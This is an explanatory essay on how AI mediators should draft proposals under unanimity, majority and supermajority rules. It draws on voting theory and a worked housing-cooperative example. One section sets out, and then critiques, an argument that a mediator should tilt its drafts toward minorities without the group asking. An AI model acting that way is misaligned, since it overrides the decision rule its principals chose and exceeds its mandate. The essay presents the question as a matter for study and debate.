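# How AI mediators should behave under unanimity and under majority rule

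## AI mediators and group decision rules

An AI mediator is a system that gathers the views of a group's members and writes a summary, a draft proposal or a question for the group. It runs on a large language model, a program that has learned to read and write from large amounts of text. A decision rule sets how many members must accept a proposal for it to pass. When the group has to make a decision, this rule affects what the mediator should write, because a draft that suits a group deciding by majority can be useless to a group in which every member has a veto.

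Much of the work on AI mediators has focused on finding statements that people who disagree can all endorse. A mediator could instead tell the group where it is split, or look after the members whom the rest would outvote. Which of these three roles a group needs depends partly on its decision rule.

### What goes in and what comes out

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical exchange. Each member writes a short paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and sends it only to the mediator. The mediator drafts several group statements, each meant to express what the members can jointly endorse, and the members rank them. The members then critique the winning statement, the mediator revises it, and they rank the new versions. The resulting text still needs the group's approval. Writing privately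 frees members from the wish to look good in front of one another, but they also miss some of the trust and empathy that grow when people talk face to face.

*Habermolt* (2026), a paper on AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, describes two alternatives to having a mediator produce a single statement. The first is Pol.is, an online platform where people vote on short statements. It groups voters by their answers and shows where the groups differ. The second, developed by other researchers, is a slate, a set of statements that together represent the range of opinion proportionally.

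Tessler and colleagues suggest that a mediator could also ask a member to clarify when it cannot confidently predict what that member would prefer. Revel (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, studied 1,173 American participants in 391 small groups to test a chatbot that helped people think through their own views before they met. Discussions after the chatbot sessions scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a standard index of discussion quality than those in groups that had done no reflection, and 0.27 higher than those in groups whose members had reflected unaided. The gains were modest and were largest where members disagreed.

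### Neither an arbitrator nor a voting rule

A mediator, unlike an arbitrator, does not decide the dispute. UNCITRAL (2021), the United Nations commission on trade law, says in its notes for human mediators that the mediator helps the parties communicate, has no authority to impose a solution, and may recommend terms if the parties ask. Many jurisdictions also bar anyone who has mediated a dispute from later judging it, unless the parties agree.

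AI systems now serve as both arbitrators and mediators. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association opened an AI arbitrator to two-party construction cases decided on documents alone (AAA-ICDR, 2025). The parties check the system's understanding of their submissions, and a human arbitrator revises the outcome where necessary and authorizes it before issuing an award. A mediator's draft, by contrast, binds nobody until the group's members accept it under their own decision rule. In *Position*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) favor this nonbinding role for AI. They would use language models to support public discussion but keep them at a distance from formal democratic decisions.

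An AI mediator with no authority can still influence a group's decision through its drafts, because members vote on the drafts they see and a proposal that nobody drafts cannot win.

A voting rule, by contrast, turns ballots into a result and has no part in wording the options. In practice, though, a mediator can contain a voting rule. The Habermas Machine, the Google DeepMind system that Tessler and colleagues discuss, predicts how each member would rank its candidate drafts and runs a simulated election on those predictions before anyone sees a draft. The internal voting rule picks the draft, and the group's own decision rule determines whether the draft takes effect.

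The rule an AI mediator uses to choose a draft may not match the rule the group uses to decide. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) criticizes the Habermas Machine's method of combining rankings, known as the Schulze method, as "inherently majoritarian" because it will override a minority to satisfy even a slight majority. Such a mediator could give a group that decides by unanimity a draft that some members would veto.

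### Majority, supermajority, unanimity and consensus

Under majority rule, a proposal passes if more than half the members accept it. A supermajority rule requires a larger share short of unanimity, such as two thirds or 80 percent. Under unanimity, every member must accept the proposal, so each has a veto.

These definitions leave open how to count people who do not vote, which can change the result. The Government of British Columbia's *Types of strata voting* (2024) gives an example for strata corporations, through which flat owners run their building. If 34 owners attend a meeting and all vote, a majority is 18, but if nine abstain, it is 13. For decisions that need an 80 percent vote, however, the province counts every eligible voter, so staying at home has the same effect as voting no.

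Unanimity also differs from consensus in whether silence counts as agreement, though people often use the two words interchangeably. Mendiguren's guide for negotiators, *Knowing and Navigating Decision Rules*, explains that unanimity requires everyone to say yes, while consensus usually requires only that nobody objects. The World Trade Organization works by consensus. The South Centre's *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO* (2026) explains that, under the organization's founding agreement, a decision stands if no member present at the meeting formally objects. As Van den Bossche points out in *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision Making*, any of the 166 members can therefore block a decision, but it has to attend and object openly.

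Western Australia's strata law, published on AustLII, distinguishes a "unanimous resolution", which needs a vote in favour from every lot in the building, from a "resolution without dissent", which needs only that no lot votes against. If the only owner who dislikes a proposal does not vote, to avoid quarrelling with the neighbours, the proposal fails as a unanimous resolution but can pass as a resolution without dissent. An AI mediator that treats an unanswered message as approval replaces the first standard with the second, possibly without anyone in the group noticing.

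### The status quo

The status quo, meaning what happens if no proposal passes, is often not neutral. In September 2024 the owners of a 39-unit building in Vancouver voted on a $3.4 million levy to repair a leaking parking garage. *The Owners, Strata Plan VR 195* (2026), a judgment of the Supreme Court of British Columbia, reports 24 votes for and 13 against, or 65 percent support. The levy would have passed under majority rule, but the law required three quarters, so it failed and the garage kept leaking. A cheaper version at about $2.5 million, which left out the new floor and drainage, won only one more vote and also failed.

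Provincial law lets a court approve a levy for necessary repairs if it has majority support but falls short of three quarters, and the court approved this one in January 2026. For the owners who voted no, the real alternative to the levy was therefore a leaking garage and a lawsuit they might lose.

A group can also reverse its default. Mendiguren's example is the WTO's procedure for trade disputes, in which a panel's report takes effect unless there is a consensus against adopting it. A single member that favors the report can therefore ensure its adoption, whereas under ordinary consensus a single member could block it.

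### A cooperative and its levy

A hypothetical case illustrates the effect of the rules. Five members of a housing cooperative, A to E, must decide what to do about a roof that needs repair. If they agree on nothing, the roof stays as it is (S). The full levy (P) pays for the whole repair and charges everyone. Q is the same levy but exempts members in hardship. R pays only for a feasibility study. Each number is a member's gain or loss compared with S.

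| Option | A | B | C | D | E | Vote against S | Passes by majority? | Passes with four of five? | Passes by unanimity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S: no action | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | – | – | – |
| P: full levy | 10 | 10 | 10 | −4 | −12 | 3 to 2 | yes | no | no |
| Q: levy with hardship exemption | 7 | 7 | 6 | 3 | −2 | 4 to 1 | yes | yes | no |
| R: feasibility study | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 to 0 | yes | yes | yes |

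Each member votes for a proposal that leaves them better off than S and against one that leaves them worse off. All three proposals pass under majority rule. If four votes in five are required, P fails. Under unanimity only R passes, and it does the least about the roof.

The votes depend only on whether each number is above or below zero. Saying that E's loss of 12 under P outweighs A's gain of 10 is a much stronger claim, because it depends on the sizes of the numbers. Tessler and colleagues question the assumption that one person's strength of preference can be weighed directly against another's. They add that a mediator that weighs preferences this way gives people a reason to exaggerate.

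The table also assumes that S is the default. Formal models of mediation often fix a default in this way; *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (2025), for instance, compares every proposal with a fixed status quo. Suppose the cooperative's bylaws imposed the full levy automatically unless all five members agreed on something else. A, B and C each do better under P than under Q, R or S, so any one of them could keep P by refusing to agree to anything else. The outcome under unanimity would then move from the study to the full levy, even though the members' preferences are the same.

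In real law, the voting rule can depend on the text of the proposal. According to the Government of British Columbia's *Special levies in stratas*, a levy that follows the standard formula for each owner's share needs three quarters of the votes, while a levy that divides the cost in some other way the owners consider fair needs a unanimous vote. A hardship exemption departs from the formula. If a mediator there softened P into Q, it would win D's vote, but the proposal would then need unanimity and E's vote alone would defeat it. In the cooperative, the same rule applies to all three proposals, whichever rule it uses.

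### Three aims

One view is that a mediator should seek agreement among these five people, which is the role Tessler and colleagues have in mind. Such a mediator might write, "All five of us support a study of the roof before we decide on a levy."

Another is to report dissent: "Three members want the full levy and two oppose it, D because it costs more than it is worth to them and E because they cannot afford it." *KITA AI* (Curto, 2026) presents a system with this aim, though its participants are AI agents representing groups that a policy would affect. When the agents fail to converge, the system treats their disagreement as a finding and explains it to policymakers, along with the reasons behind each position.

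A mediator can also try to protect minorities, meaning the members on the smaller side of the question at hand, as in the statement "No levy should begin until the member it would hurt most has accepted the terms of an exemption." *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* argues for building such protection into the method, with guarantees of minority influence that hold whatever the group is discussing.

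One text often can't serve all three aims. The sentence about the study is true, and all five members would sign it, but a reader who saw only that sentence wouldn't know that the cooperative is split three to two over the levy. Tessler and colleagues see a related danger in large groups, where a mediator that aims only for endorsement may produce short, bland statements with little substance.

Seeking agreement can also fail to protect a minority. If the rule requires four votes in five, a mediator looking for a proposal that will pass can stop at Q, which has the votes but leaves E worse off than if the group had done nothing. Of the three proposals, only R leaves E no worse off, but it gives the other four members much less than they could have had.

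Reporting dissent conflicts with protecting dissenters when speaking up is risky. In a group of five, a line about a member who cannot afford the levy identifies E even without the name. Under UNCITRAL's notes, a human mediator may not pass on what a party has asked to keep confidential, so an AI mediator that learned of E's money troubles in private may have to leave out the fact that explains E's vote.

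*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) tested a way around the problem in groups of senior and junior members. A junior could send a private message to the AI system, which paraphrased it and posted it among its own counterarguments so that the source stayed unclear. However, seniors often discounted messages from the AI, and juniors felt that the reworded point was less their own.

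Leaving out dissent also causes problems. The owners who opposed the Vancouver levy in court objected to the scope of the project, to improvements they thought would mainly benefit the ground-floor units, and to the financial burden, but said they had no objection to necessary repairs. Somebody drafting the next proposal would need to know all of this and couldn't learn it from the 24 to 13 vote count.

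Changing the draft can even change who is in the minority. D opposes P and supports Q, so a mediator that replaces P (the full levy) with Q (the exemption) moves D to the winning side and leaves E as the only one in the minority. In larger groups, the minority can be hard to identify. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well AI summaries cover minority opinions and identified those opinions in two ways, by asking people whether they thought their view differed from that of most Americans and by using software to pick out unusual answers.

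The cooperative's mediator has five private opinions and has not yet written anything. Which text should it write, given the rule the members will use to decide, and what should it say about those who disagree?

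## What unanimity and majority rule protect, and what they cost

What the mediator should write depends partly on how the cooperative's rule already protects D and E, and on what A, B and C give up for that protection. Economists and political scientists have argued about this trade-off since the 1960s, often by asking which rule a person would want before knowing which side of each question they would be on.

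### Harm and effort

In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock (1962) imagine a group member choosing a rule for a long series of future decisions. The member expects to bear two costs, both of which depend on how many people must agree before the group acts.

The external cost is the harm a member expects from decisions that others make against the member's interests. If any one resident of a town could order road repairs at the taxpayers' expense, each would have their own street fixed and leave the others to pay most of the bill. The external cost falls as more people have to agree, and it is zero under unanimity because nobody will consent to their own loss.

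The other is the decision-making cost, the time and effort that go into reaching agreement. It rises with the number who must agree, slowly at first, because the others can replace a member who demands too much. Near unanimity, everyone's consent is essential, so a member can gain by becoming a holdout, someone who withholds acceptance to win concessions. Buchanan and Tullock count the deals that never happen as part of this cost, and they think it could approach infinity in a large group.

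C(k) is the external cost when k members must agree, and D(k) is the decision-making cost. The member wants the k that makes C(k) + D(k) smallest. Since C falls and D rises as k grows, that k can be anywhere from 1 to all N, depending on how steep each curve is. When a decision could take away someone's property, C stays high until almost everyone must agree, so a rule close to unanimity may be worth its higher decision-making cost. For routine services, a smaller k is enough. The argument gives majority rule no special status, because that would require a sharp bend in one of the curves at the halfway mark, and Buchanan and Tullock see no reason to expect one.

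A rule slightly short of unanimity can save much of the effort of reaching agreement. A later chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, describes towns where a zoning exception fails if 20 percent of the nearby owners object. An owner who turns down fair compensation there risks getting nothing, because too few neighbors may join the protest. E would face the same risk in the cooperative under a four-fifths rule, because E alone could no longer block Q, the levy with a hardship exemption. The chapter adds that members of sharply divided groups want something near unanimity because they fear one another's decisions, but they also bargain hardest, so unanimity takes them more effort to reach.

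Hoffer and Niederjohn (2025), in *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent*, tested the theory on 17 groups of five. In each of nine rounds, a group chose how many yes votes to require and then had to agree on a point on a grid, where each member had a different favorite point. Members lost money according to how far the chosen point was from their favorite, and the group paid a fee for each vote it collected. When votes were expensive and distance was cheap, participants wanted to require 2.18 votes on average. When votes were cheap and distance was expensive, they wanted 3.66. No group ever chose unanimity. Because the experimenters set the price of agreement, the result shows that people respond sensibly to that price when they can see it, but not how hard agreement is to reach in a real meeting about a roof.

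### How often members get their way

Rae, in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, also asked how many people should have to agree, but used a simpler measure, now called responsiveness. Nakada, Nitzan and Ui (2025), in *Robust Voting under Uncertainty*, define it as the probability that the group's decision matches a given member's preference. Taylor (1969), in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, proved Rae's result that simple majority rule does best by this measure. Straffin (1977), in *Majority rule and general decision rules*, adds that majority rule has the highest average responsiveness of any rule, and that no other rule equals it when the number of members is odd.

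Majority rule always sides with the larger group, so for any pattern of votes it satisfies at least as many members as any other rule would. It therefore also satisfies at least as many on average.

If five members each independently have an even chance of favoring a change, the probability that a given member gets their way under majority rule is 11/16. The member needs at least two of the other four to agree with them. Those four can vote in 16 equally likely ways. Exactly two agree with the member in 6 of these, exactly three agree in 4, and all four agree in 1, for a total of 11.

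Under unanimity, a member who opposes the change always gets their way. A member who favors it needs all four others to agree, which happens with probability 1/16. A member's overall chance of getting their way is therefore ½ × 1 + ½ × 1/16 = 17/32.

| Votes needed for change | A member who wants change gets it | A member who opposes change stops it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 11/16 | 11/16 | 11/16 (69%) |
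| 4 of 5 | 5/16 | 15/16 | 5/8 (63%) |
| 5 of 5 | 1/16 | 16/16 | 17/32 (53%) |

Unanimity is barely better on this measure than a coin toss, which would match a member's view half the time. This is because moving from majority rule to unanimity raises an opponent's chances by 5/16 but cuts a supporter's by 10/16, as the middle columns show.

### What the average hides

These numbers are averages over interchangeable members, but in many groups the members aren't interchangeable. Suppose A, B and C always vote together, D and E always vote the other way, and each bloc is equally likely to be the one that wants change. Under majority rule, A, B and C always get their way and D and E never do. The average is 3/5, which no rule can beat, but no member's own rate is close to it. Under unanimity, no proposal ever passes, so the cooperative can't do anything, but the blocs are equal because each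 member gets their way whenever their own bloc opposes change, which is half the time.

D and E are then a persistent minority, on the losing side of most questions. *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* (2021) argues that majority rule fails such people even by the standard of political equality. Their votes count the same as everyone else's, but the majority has power simply because it is larger.

Responsiveness also treats every win as the same size. *Preventing the Tyranny of the Majority* (Engelmann, Grüner and colleagues, 2017) derives the threshold that gives the largest total payoff when gains and losses differ. Let *G* be the average gain of those who benefit from a change, *L* the average loss of those it hurts, and *n* the number of members. If *a* members are in favor, the change is worth making when *aG* is greater than (*n* − *a*)*L*, so the best threshold is *nL*/(*G* + *L*), rounded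 up. In one of the paper's examples, supporters gain €2 each and opponents lose €5 each. For five people the formula gives 25/7, or about 3.6, so four should have to agree. With only three in favor, supporters would gain €6 in total and opponents would lose €10.

They then asked 130 people, in groups of five, to choose thresholds for 21 such cases before learning their own stakes. People moved the threshold in the right direction but not far enough. A rule requiring unanimity for one side or the other was best in a third of the cases, but 73 percent of participants never proposed one. On average, the chosen rules would have lost more than a third of the available gains. Participants only voted and never bargained, so fear of holdouts can't have been a good reason to avoid unanimity.

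Majority rule isn't always best when it matters how strongly members feel, even if the members look alike in advance. In *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, Schmitz and Tröger (2010) find cases with correlated preferences in which another rule leaves every member better off in expectation.

The case for unanimity also assumes that doing nothing is harmless. The external cost reaches zero only if one leaves out the harm the group does by failing to act, as with the leaking garage in Vancouver. Buchanan and Tullock acknowledge this in *The Rule of Unanimity*, another chapter of the book, where they treat a failure to take useful joint action as an external cost that remains. A veto does not remove that cost, and it may give the least protection to the member who most needs the roof repaired.

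### The case against supermajorities

Schwartzberg's *Counting the Many* argues that supermajority rules, such as two-thirds or four-fifths, mostly don't deserve their reputation as a sensible compromise between majority rule, which can be too hard on minorities, and unanimity, which can be too slow. They began as a remedy for unanimity, in papal elections and elsewhere, because they let a body reach a decision despite human error and lasting disagreement. They became mainly a remedy for majority rule only in the last two centuries or so.

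Schwartzberg's central objection to supermajority rules is that they give some citizens' judgments more weight than others'. In 2005, 57.7 percent of voters in British Columbia supported a new electoral system designed by a citizens' assembly, with majorities in 77 of 79 districts. The measure failed because it needed 60 percent of the province-wide vote. Supermajority thresholds also don't protect only the vulnerable, since any minority with enough votes can use them. Powerful minorities have used the filibuster, which lets a minority of US senators block a bill, against civil rights laws. Schwartzberg accepts that the extra weight may be justified in a few settings, such as juries.

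McGann (2002), in *The tyranny of the super majority*, goes further and argues that majority rule protects the worst-off minority better than any higher threshold. For example, eight voters might each want an outcome close to their own position, with three at point a, three at b and two at c. Under majority rule, any two camps can supply the five votes a proposal needs, so the pair at c are as useful to a coalition as either larger camp. If the threshold rises to six, the camps at a and b can still pass a proposal together, but c plus either of them falls one vote short. The higher threshold, which was meant to protect small groups, therefore removes the smallest camp's bargaining power.

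McGann also proves more generally that, as the number of votes needed goes up, the worst outcome a member could not overturn by joining with others can get worse but never better. Someone who didn't know their future position and wanted to avoid the worst case would therefore choose majority rule.

The proof is sound, but it should reassure a minority only if that minority can find partners. D and E can overturn a bad decision under majority rule if one of A, B and C will sometimes join them, perhaps in return for support on another question. If the three always vote together, D and E can't form a majority, even though the rule allows any coalition. McGann's argument is strongest for bodies that decide many things with shifting alliances, and weak for a cooperative with two fixed camps.

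A four-fifths rule also favors the status quo. With the levy, P, the full levy, fails with three votes, while S, leaving the roof alone, prevails with two, even though S couldn't win four votes either. Goodin and List (2003), in *Special Majorities Rationalized*, trace this to an asymmetry in how groups usually apply such rules. A group could hold both options to the same standard and make no decision unless one of them reached four votes, but the roof would go on leaking in the meantime. They prove that no rule can give minorities a veto, treat the options equally and also avoid deadlock whenever one option has more votes than the other, though a rule can do any two of these. A group therefore needs a reason to favor the status quo. Criminal courts have one in the presumption of innocence, but it is harder to think of one for leaving a leaking roof alone.

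### Answering objections without obeying them

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, tries to protect objectors without giving each of them a veto. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) describes its method, called rough consensus. A working group has to consider every objection properly and give the objector a reasoned answer, but it does not have to change the proposal to accommodate the objection. The chair judges whether the group has done enough, and an objector who disagrees can appeal.

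Rough consensus depends on whether the group has answered the objections, not on how many people are on each side. If 100 people endorse a protocol and nobody answers the five who warn that it will congest the network, there is no consensus. The chair can still declare rough consensus when an objector recruits 100 colleagues to repeat a complaint that the group has already answered. Resnick recommends asking "Can anyone not live with choice A?" rather than whether everyone is happy with A, because the answers then separate serious problems from matters of taste.

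He also warns chairs about two kinds of false agreement. Sometimes a minority gives up from exhaustion, with its objection still unanswered. At other times, two camps each drop their objection to the other's proposal, and the final document has two flaws. A mediator that only tracked who accepts the current draft would record both as progress. To catch them, it would need a separate list of objections and the responses to them.

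The method suits engineering better than it suits the levy. An IETF chair can test an objection against what the protocol has to do. E's objection is that E can't afford to pay, and there is no technical requirement for judging how much that should count. The others could listen carefully, reply that the roof cannot wait, and pass P. E would have been heard and given a reason, but would still be 12 worse off. An AI mediator acting as chair would also decide whether E's objection had received a fair answer, which would give it much more authority than drafting a text.

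### A vote if consensus fails

A group can also look for consensus first and hold a majority vote if it doesn't find one. In the cooperative, this gives the majority nearly everything, though it sounds like a gentler form of majority rule.

If the talks fail, P wins the vote by 3 to 2, whether its opponent is S, Q or the feasibility study, R. So D and E now compare a draft with a levy that costs D 4 and E 12, rather than with an unrepaired roof. Both would now accept Q, which E would have vetoed under plain unanimity. But A, B and C have little reason to offer it, because they get 7, 7 and 6 from Q and 10 each from waiting for the vote. As with a bylaw that imposes the full levy by default, any one of them can secure P by refusing Q.

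The mediator needs a text that leaves all five at least as well off as P, and none of the other options does. If it were told only that the cooperative "decides by consensus", it would mistakenly look for a text that leaves all five better off than S.

Uncertainty about the vote can make a compromise acceptable to everyone. Suppose P would win with probability p, S would be the result if it lost, and members judge a gamble by its average payoff. C prefers Q to waiting when 6 is greater than 10p, or p is below 0.6. A and B prefer it when p is below 0.7. E prefers it when −2 is greater than −12p, or p is above 1/6, and D always prefers it. All five would therefore accept Q if p were between 1/6 and 0.6. A mediator able to predict votes well, as the Habermas Machine tries to do with rankings, could wreck this compromise by telling A, B and C that they are sure to win.

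Raising the threshold for the fallback vote would also help. If passing a proposal required four out of five votes, P would fail, and Q would be the best proposal that A, B and C could still pass.

Resnick thinks resorting to a vote does lasting damage. When a working group gives up on a bitter argument and goes with the majority, he writes, people in later arguments take sides sooner and dig in. His claim rests on experience as a participant rather than measurement, but it is plausible because members who expect to win a vote have less reason to keep talking.

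### Offsetting the rule or carrying it out

Since every rule leaves somebody exposed, one view is that the mediator should make up for the rule's weakness. The argument runs as follows.

1. Majority rule exposes the members it outvotes, above all those with much to lose or who lose repeatedly. Unanimity exposes the members who need something to change.
2. Groups often have a rule that fits their stakes badly.
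3. A mediator can influence what passes through its drafts, without breaking the rule.
4. Anyone who can prevent a foreseeable harm at little cost to others should do so.

Under majority rule, therefore, the mediator should lean toward the minority, perhaps by drafting Q when the majority would be content with P. Under unanimity it should lean toward the members whom the status quo hurts, and put some pressure on a holdout. The best evidence that voting rules fit the stakes badly comes from Engelmann and colleagues, whose participants protected minorities too little even when they could see the stakes. The levy looks like an example, since P beats Q in a vote even though the members' gains and losses add up to 21 for Q and 14 for P.

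But nobody has told the mediator how far to favor the minority. Under Q, A and B each lose 3 and C loses 4. Deciding whether that is "little" compared with what D and E gain requires weighing some people's losses against other people's gains, which the group never asked the mediator to do. If the mediator refuses to put forward anything that E would reject, it has replaced majority rule with unanimity, and E can now hold out against the mediator instead of against the neighbors. A milder version of this view has the mediator draft Q and offer it alongside P. That is much easier to defend, but it does much less for E, because P still wins unless A, B or C switches to Q.

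The rival view is that the mediator should carry out the rule the group chose and leave its balance alone.

1. Members agreed to the rule before they knew who would win under it, so it is a fair settlement between the harm of being outvoted and the effort of agreeing.
2. People are able to make that settlement sensibly.
3. A mediator that tilts its drafts changes the settlement without asking them.
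4. The mediator has no authority beyond what the group has given it.

On this view, the mediator helps members use their rule. In a majority-rule cooperative, it drafts P, drafts Q as well if D or E asks, and explains accurately what each would do. Under unanimity, it searches for something better than R that all five can accept, and it doesn't press E to give up the veto. Hoffer and Niederjohn's findings lend this view some support, since their groups raised and lowered the voting threshold roughly as the costs warranted.

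The weakest part of the view is its claim about how the members came to agree. Buchanan and Tullock's case for such agreements depends on uncertainty, since people who can't tell whether they will win or lose have reason to choose a rule that is good for members in general. They add that the analysis has little relevance where a society divides into predictable coalitions and one of them is clearly dominant when the rules are made. If A, B and C founded the cooperative, already agreed about most things and picked majority rule for that reason, a mediator that faithfully applies the rule serves their advantage. The experiments don't answer this objection, because in both of them people chose the rule before they knew their own positions. Many real groups never chose their rule. The Vancouver owners, for example, got their three-quarters rule from a provincial statute.

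A defender can answer that members should change a bad rule openly instead of having the mediator correct for it in each draft. That is right when the members can change the rule, but if the change needs the votes of those who benefit from the rule, D and E may have to wait a long time for it.

In practice, the two views differ most over proposals that nobody has requested. A mediator that offsets the rule would draft the hardship exemption without being asked, while one that strictly carries out the rule would wait for a member to request it. With the second mediator, the cooperative may never vote on an exemption if neither D nor E thinks of one.

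## How the voting rule changes what people reveal beforehand

Besides wanting different things, the cooperative's members may know different things about the roof. Member A may have seen the stains on the top-floor ceiling, D may have a contractor's quote, and E may remember why the last repair failed. A mediator can use only what members tell it, and the voting rule affects what they have reason to tell it.

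### One vote among nine

The standard model goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 work on juries. In one example, nine people must choose red or blue. One color is correct, and each is equally likely at the start. Each person privately receives a signal, red or blue, that is right 70 percent of the time, independently of the other signals. All nine want the group to be right and consider both kinds of error equally bad. If everyone votes for the color of their own signal, majority rule picks the correct color about 90 percent of the time.

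Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, asked whether a sensible person would vote that way. A vote changes the result only when it is pivotal, meaning that the other votes don't settle the result. Someone who cares about the result should therefore consider what is probably true when their vote is pivotal.

Suppose red needs all nine votes and the other eight people vote their signals. A voter with a blue signal is pivotal only if all eight others vote red, in which case there are eight red signals and one blue. Each red signal multiplies the odds on red by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and each blue signal divides them by the same amount. The odds are then (7/3)⁷, about 377 to 1, so red has about a 99.7 percent chance of being correct. The voter should therefore vote red despite the blue signal.

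If red needs only five of nine votes, one person's vote changes the result only when the other eight split four to four. Their signals then cancel out, so a voter with a blue signal should see a 30 percent chance that red is correct, and voting blue makes sense.

| Votes needed for red | How the other eight voted, if the ninth is pivotal | Chance that red is correct, given a blue signal |
|---|---|---|
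| 5 | 4 red, 4 blue | 30% |
| 6 | 5 red, 3 blue | 70% |
| 7 | 6 red, 2 blue | 93% |
| 8 | 7 red, 1 blue | 98.6% |
| 9 | 8 red, 0 blue | 99.7% |

Under unanimity, though, people can't all ignore a blue signal, because eight red votes would then carry no information. In equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing only their own behavior, people with a red signal always vote red, and people with a blue signal vote red about 77 percent of the time. The group then picks red in 20 percent of the cases where blue is correct, compared with 10 percent under majority rule. It also fails to pick red in 48 percent of the cases where red is correct. If red means conviction, unanimity convicts twice as many innocent people as majority rule does, even though it is meant to protect them.

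The calculation depends heavily on the signals being independent, an assumption that *When consensus acquits* criticizes in the formal study of verdicts. If the other eight voters had all relied on the same contractor's report, their votes would count as a single red signal. That signal would cancel the ninth voter's blue one, and the chance that red is correct would be 50 percent instead of 99.7 percent.

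### Talking first

Nobody in this model talks before voting. If the nine could pool their signals honestly, they would all favor the color that more signals supported, and the group would be right 90 percent of the time under any of the rules. Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) uses similar reasoning to defend unanimity. It identifies conditions under which jurors vote honestly once they can communicate or once a mistrial is possible, and shows that unanimous verdicts then produce the fewest errors.

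Members can easily share information honestly when they want the same thing. *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules* (Austen-Smith and Feddersen, 2005) studies people who agree on the aim but differ in how much evidence they need. In the main example, three jurors each have a private signal of guilt or innocence. A cautious juror wants to convict only if all three signals point to guilt, while a ready juror wants to convict if at least one does. Each juror knows their own type but not the others'. They simultaneously report their signals in a straw poll, where nobody can check the reports, and then vote.

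Consider a ready juror with an innocent signal, under majority rule. If the others report honestly, this juror's report changes the verdict in only two situations:

- Both of the others are cautious and have guilty signals. A false report of guilt persuades them to convict, which the ready juror wants.
- Both of the others are ready and have innocent signals. A false report leads them to convict someone whom all three signals point to as innocent, and the liar, who now wants an acquittal, is outnumbered.

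If signals are right 70 percent of the time and each of the other jurors has an even chance of being cautious, lying helps with a probability of 5.25 percent and backfires with a probability of 9.25 percent, so the juror should tell the truth.

This works only if the jurors are quite unsure whether the others are cautious. Under Austen-Smith and Feddersen's condition for honesty, when signals are right 70 percent of the time, both types tell the truth only if the chance that any given juror is cautious is between about 43 and 57 percent. When signals are right 90 percent of the time, the range widens to between 26 and 74 percent, because a juror with an accurate signal expects the others to have seen the same thing. If everyone knows that the other two are cautious, the ready juror risks nothing by lying, and honesty breaks down under majority rule as well.

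Under unanimity, a ready juror risks nothing by falsely reporting guilt. If the other two then report innocence, the juror can vote to acquit, and that one vote decides the outcome. The lie helps whenever both of the others have guilty signals and at least one of them is cautious.

Austen-Smith and Feddersen prove that this holds for groups of any size. Under unanimity, everyone can be fully honest in equilibrium only if it is common knowledge that all members would agree on the right choice for every possible set of evidence. They assume that everyone agrees which choice a given piece of evidence supports, that any mix of evidence and preferences could occur, and that some evidence would persuade everyone to leave the status quo. If full honesty is possible under unanimity, it is also possible under every other rule, but the reverse isn't true.

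The theorem covers only full honesty, but a group can decide well on partial information. Austen-Smith and Feddersen leave open how the rules compare in general when members reveal only some of what they know. Their companion paper, *Deliberation and Voting Rules*, compares them in a three-person committee and finds that majority rule, on balance, leads to more information sharing and fewer errors.

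### Evidence that others can check

The jurors in that example can invent a signal. In *Deliberation with Evidence*, Mathis (2011) lets members support their claims with verifiable evidence, which reverses the ranking and makes unanimity the only rule that always allows full disclosure. The reversal assumes that members can prove information that favors the alternative to the status quo, as stated in an earlier version, *Deliberation with Partially Verifiable Information* (Mathis, 2006).

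Suppose E, a member of the cooperative who dreads the levy, has a photograph of damp in the roof timbers. Under majority rule, E has a reason to hide it, because it might persuade a wavering neighbor to vote for the levy, which E would then have to pay. Under unanimity, E can show the photograph and still block the levy by voting no. A, who wants the levy, would exaggerate the damp under either rule, but can't produce a photograph of damp that doesn't exist.

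A veto therefore makes it safe to reveal evidence for change, and also safe to overstate it. Checking the evidence stops the overstatement, but it helps less under majority rule, where people also have a reason to withhold inconvenient evidence that others then can't check.

Mathis also reverses the finding about preferences, showing that when evidence is verifiable, uncertainty about what others want prevents full sharing under fairly general conditions. A plausible reason is that people can interpret silence only if they know what the silent person would want to hide. Suppose E lives under the roof but offers no photographs. The others may suspect damp if they all know that E opposes the levy, but they can infer very little from E's silence if they have no idea what E wants.

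The reversal depends on everyone being known to have some evidence. If some members might have none, a supporter of the levy who has seen a reassuring survey can say nothing and pass for someone who has seen no survey. The veto makes this safe too, because the supporter can still vote no if the rest of the evidence turns out badly.

Both sets of results also assume the two options are fixed. In a real negotiation, E might hide the photograph even under unanimity, because neighbors who think the repair is urgent will expect E to give way sooner. They will offer a larger exemption if they believe E doubts that any repair is needed. The models leave out this kind of bargaining, which is much of what a mediator handles when it can redraft the proposal.

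### Which outcomes each rule allows

*Deliberative Voting* (Gerardi and Yariv, 2006) places no limits on how members talk before they vote. They can speak in any order, for any number of rounds, publicly or in private. The paper compares the outcomes each voting rule could produce in equilibrium and finds that every rule short of unanimity allows exactly the same set. A simple majority, for example, allows the same outcomes as a requirement of eleven votes out of twelve. Unanimity allows only outcomes in that set, and sometimes not all of them.

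The proof uses an imaginary impartial mediator.

1. Take any outcome that a group could reach by some form of discussion under one of these rules.
2. Have the members report what they know to the mediator, who works out which option the original discussion would have led to and recommends that everybody vote for it.
3. If the others follow the recommendation, one person who disobeys changes nothing, so nobody gains by disobeying.
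4. Whether a member gains by lying to the mediator depends on how reports affect the choice of option. That is the same whichever of these rules the group uses.

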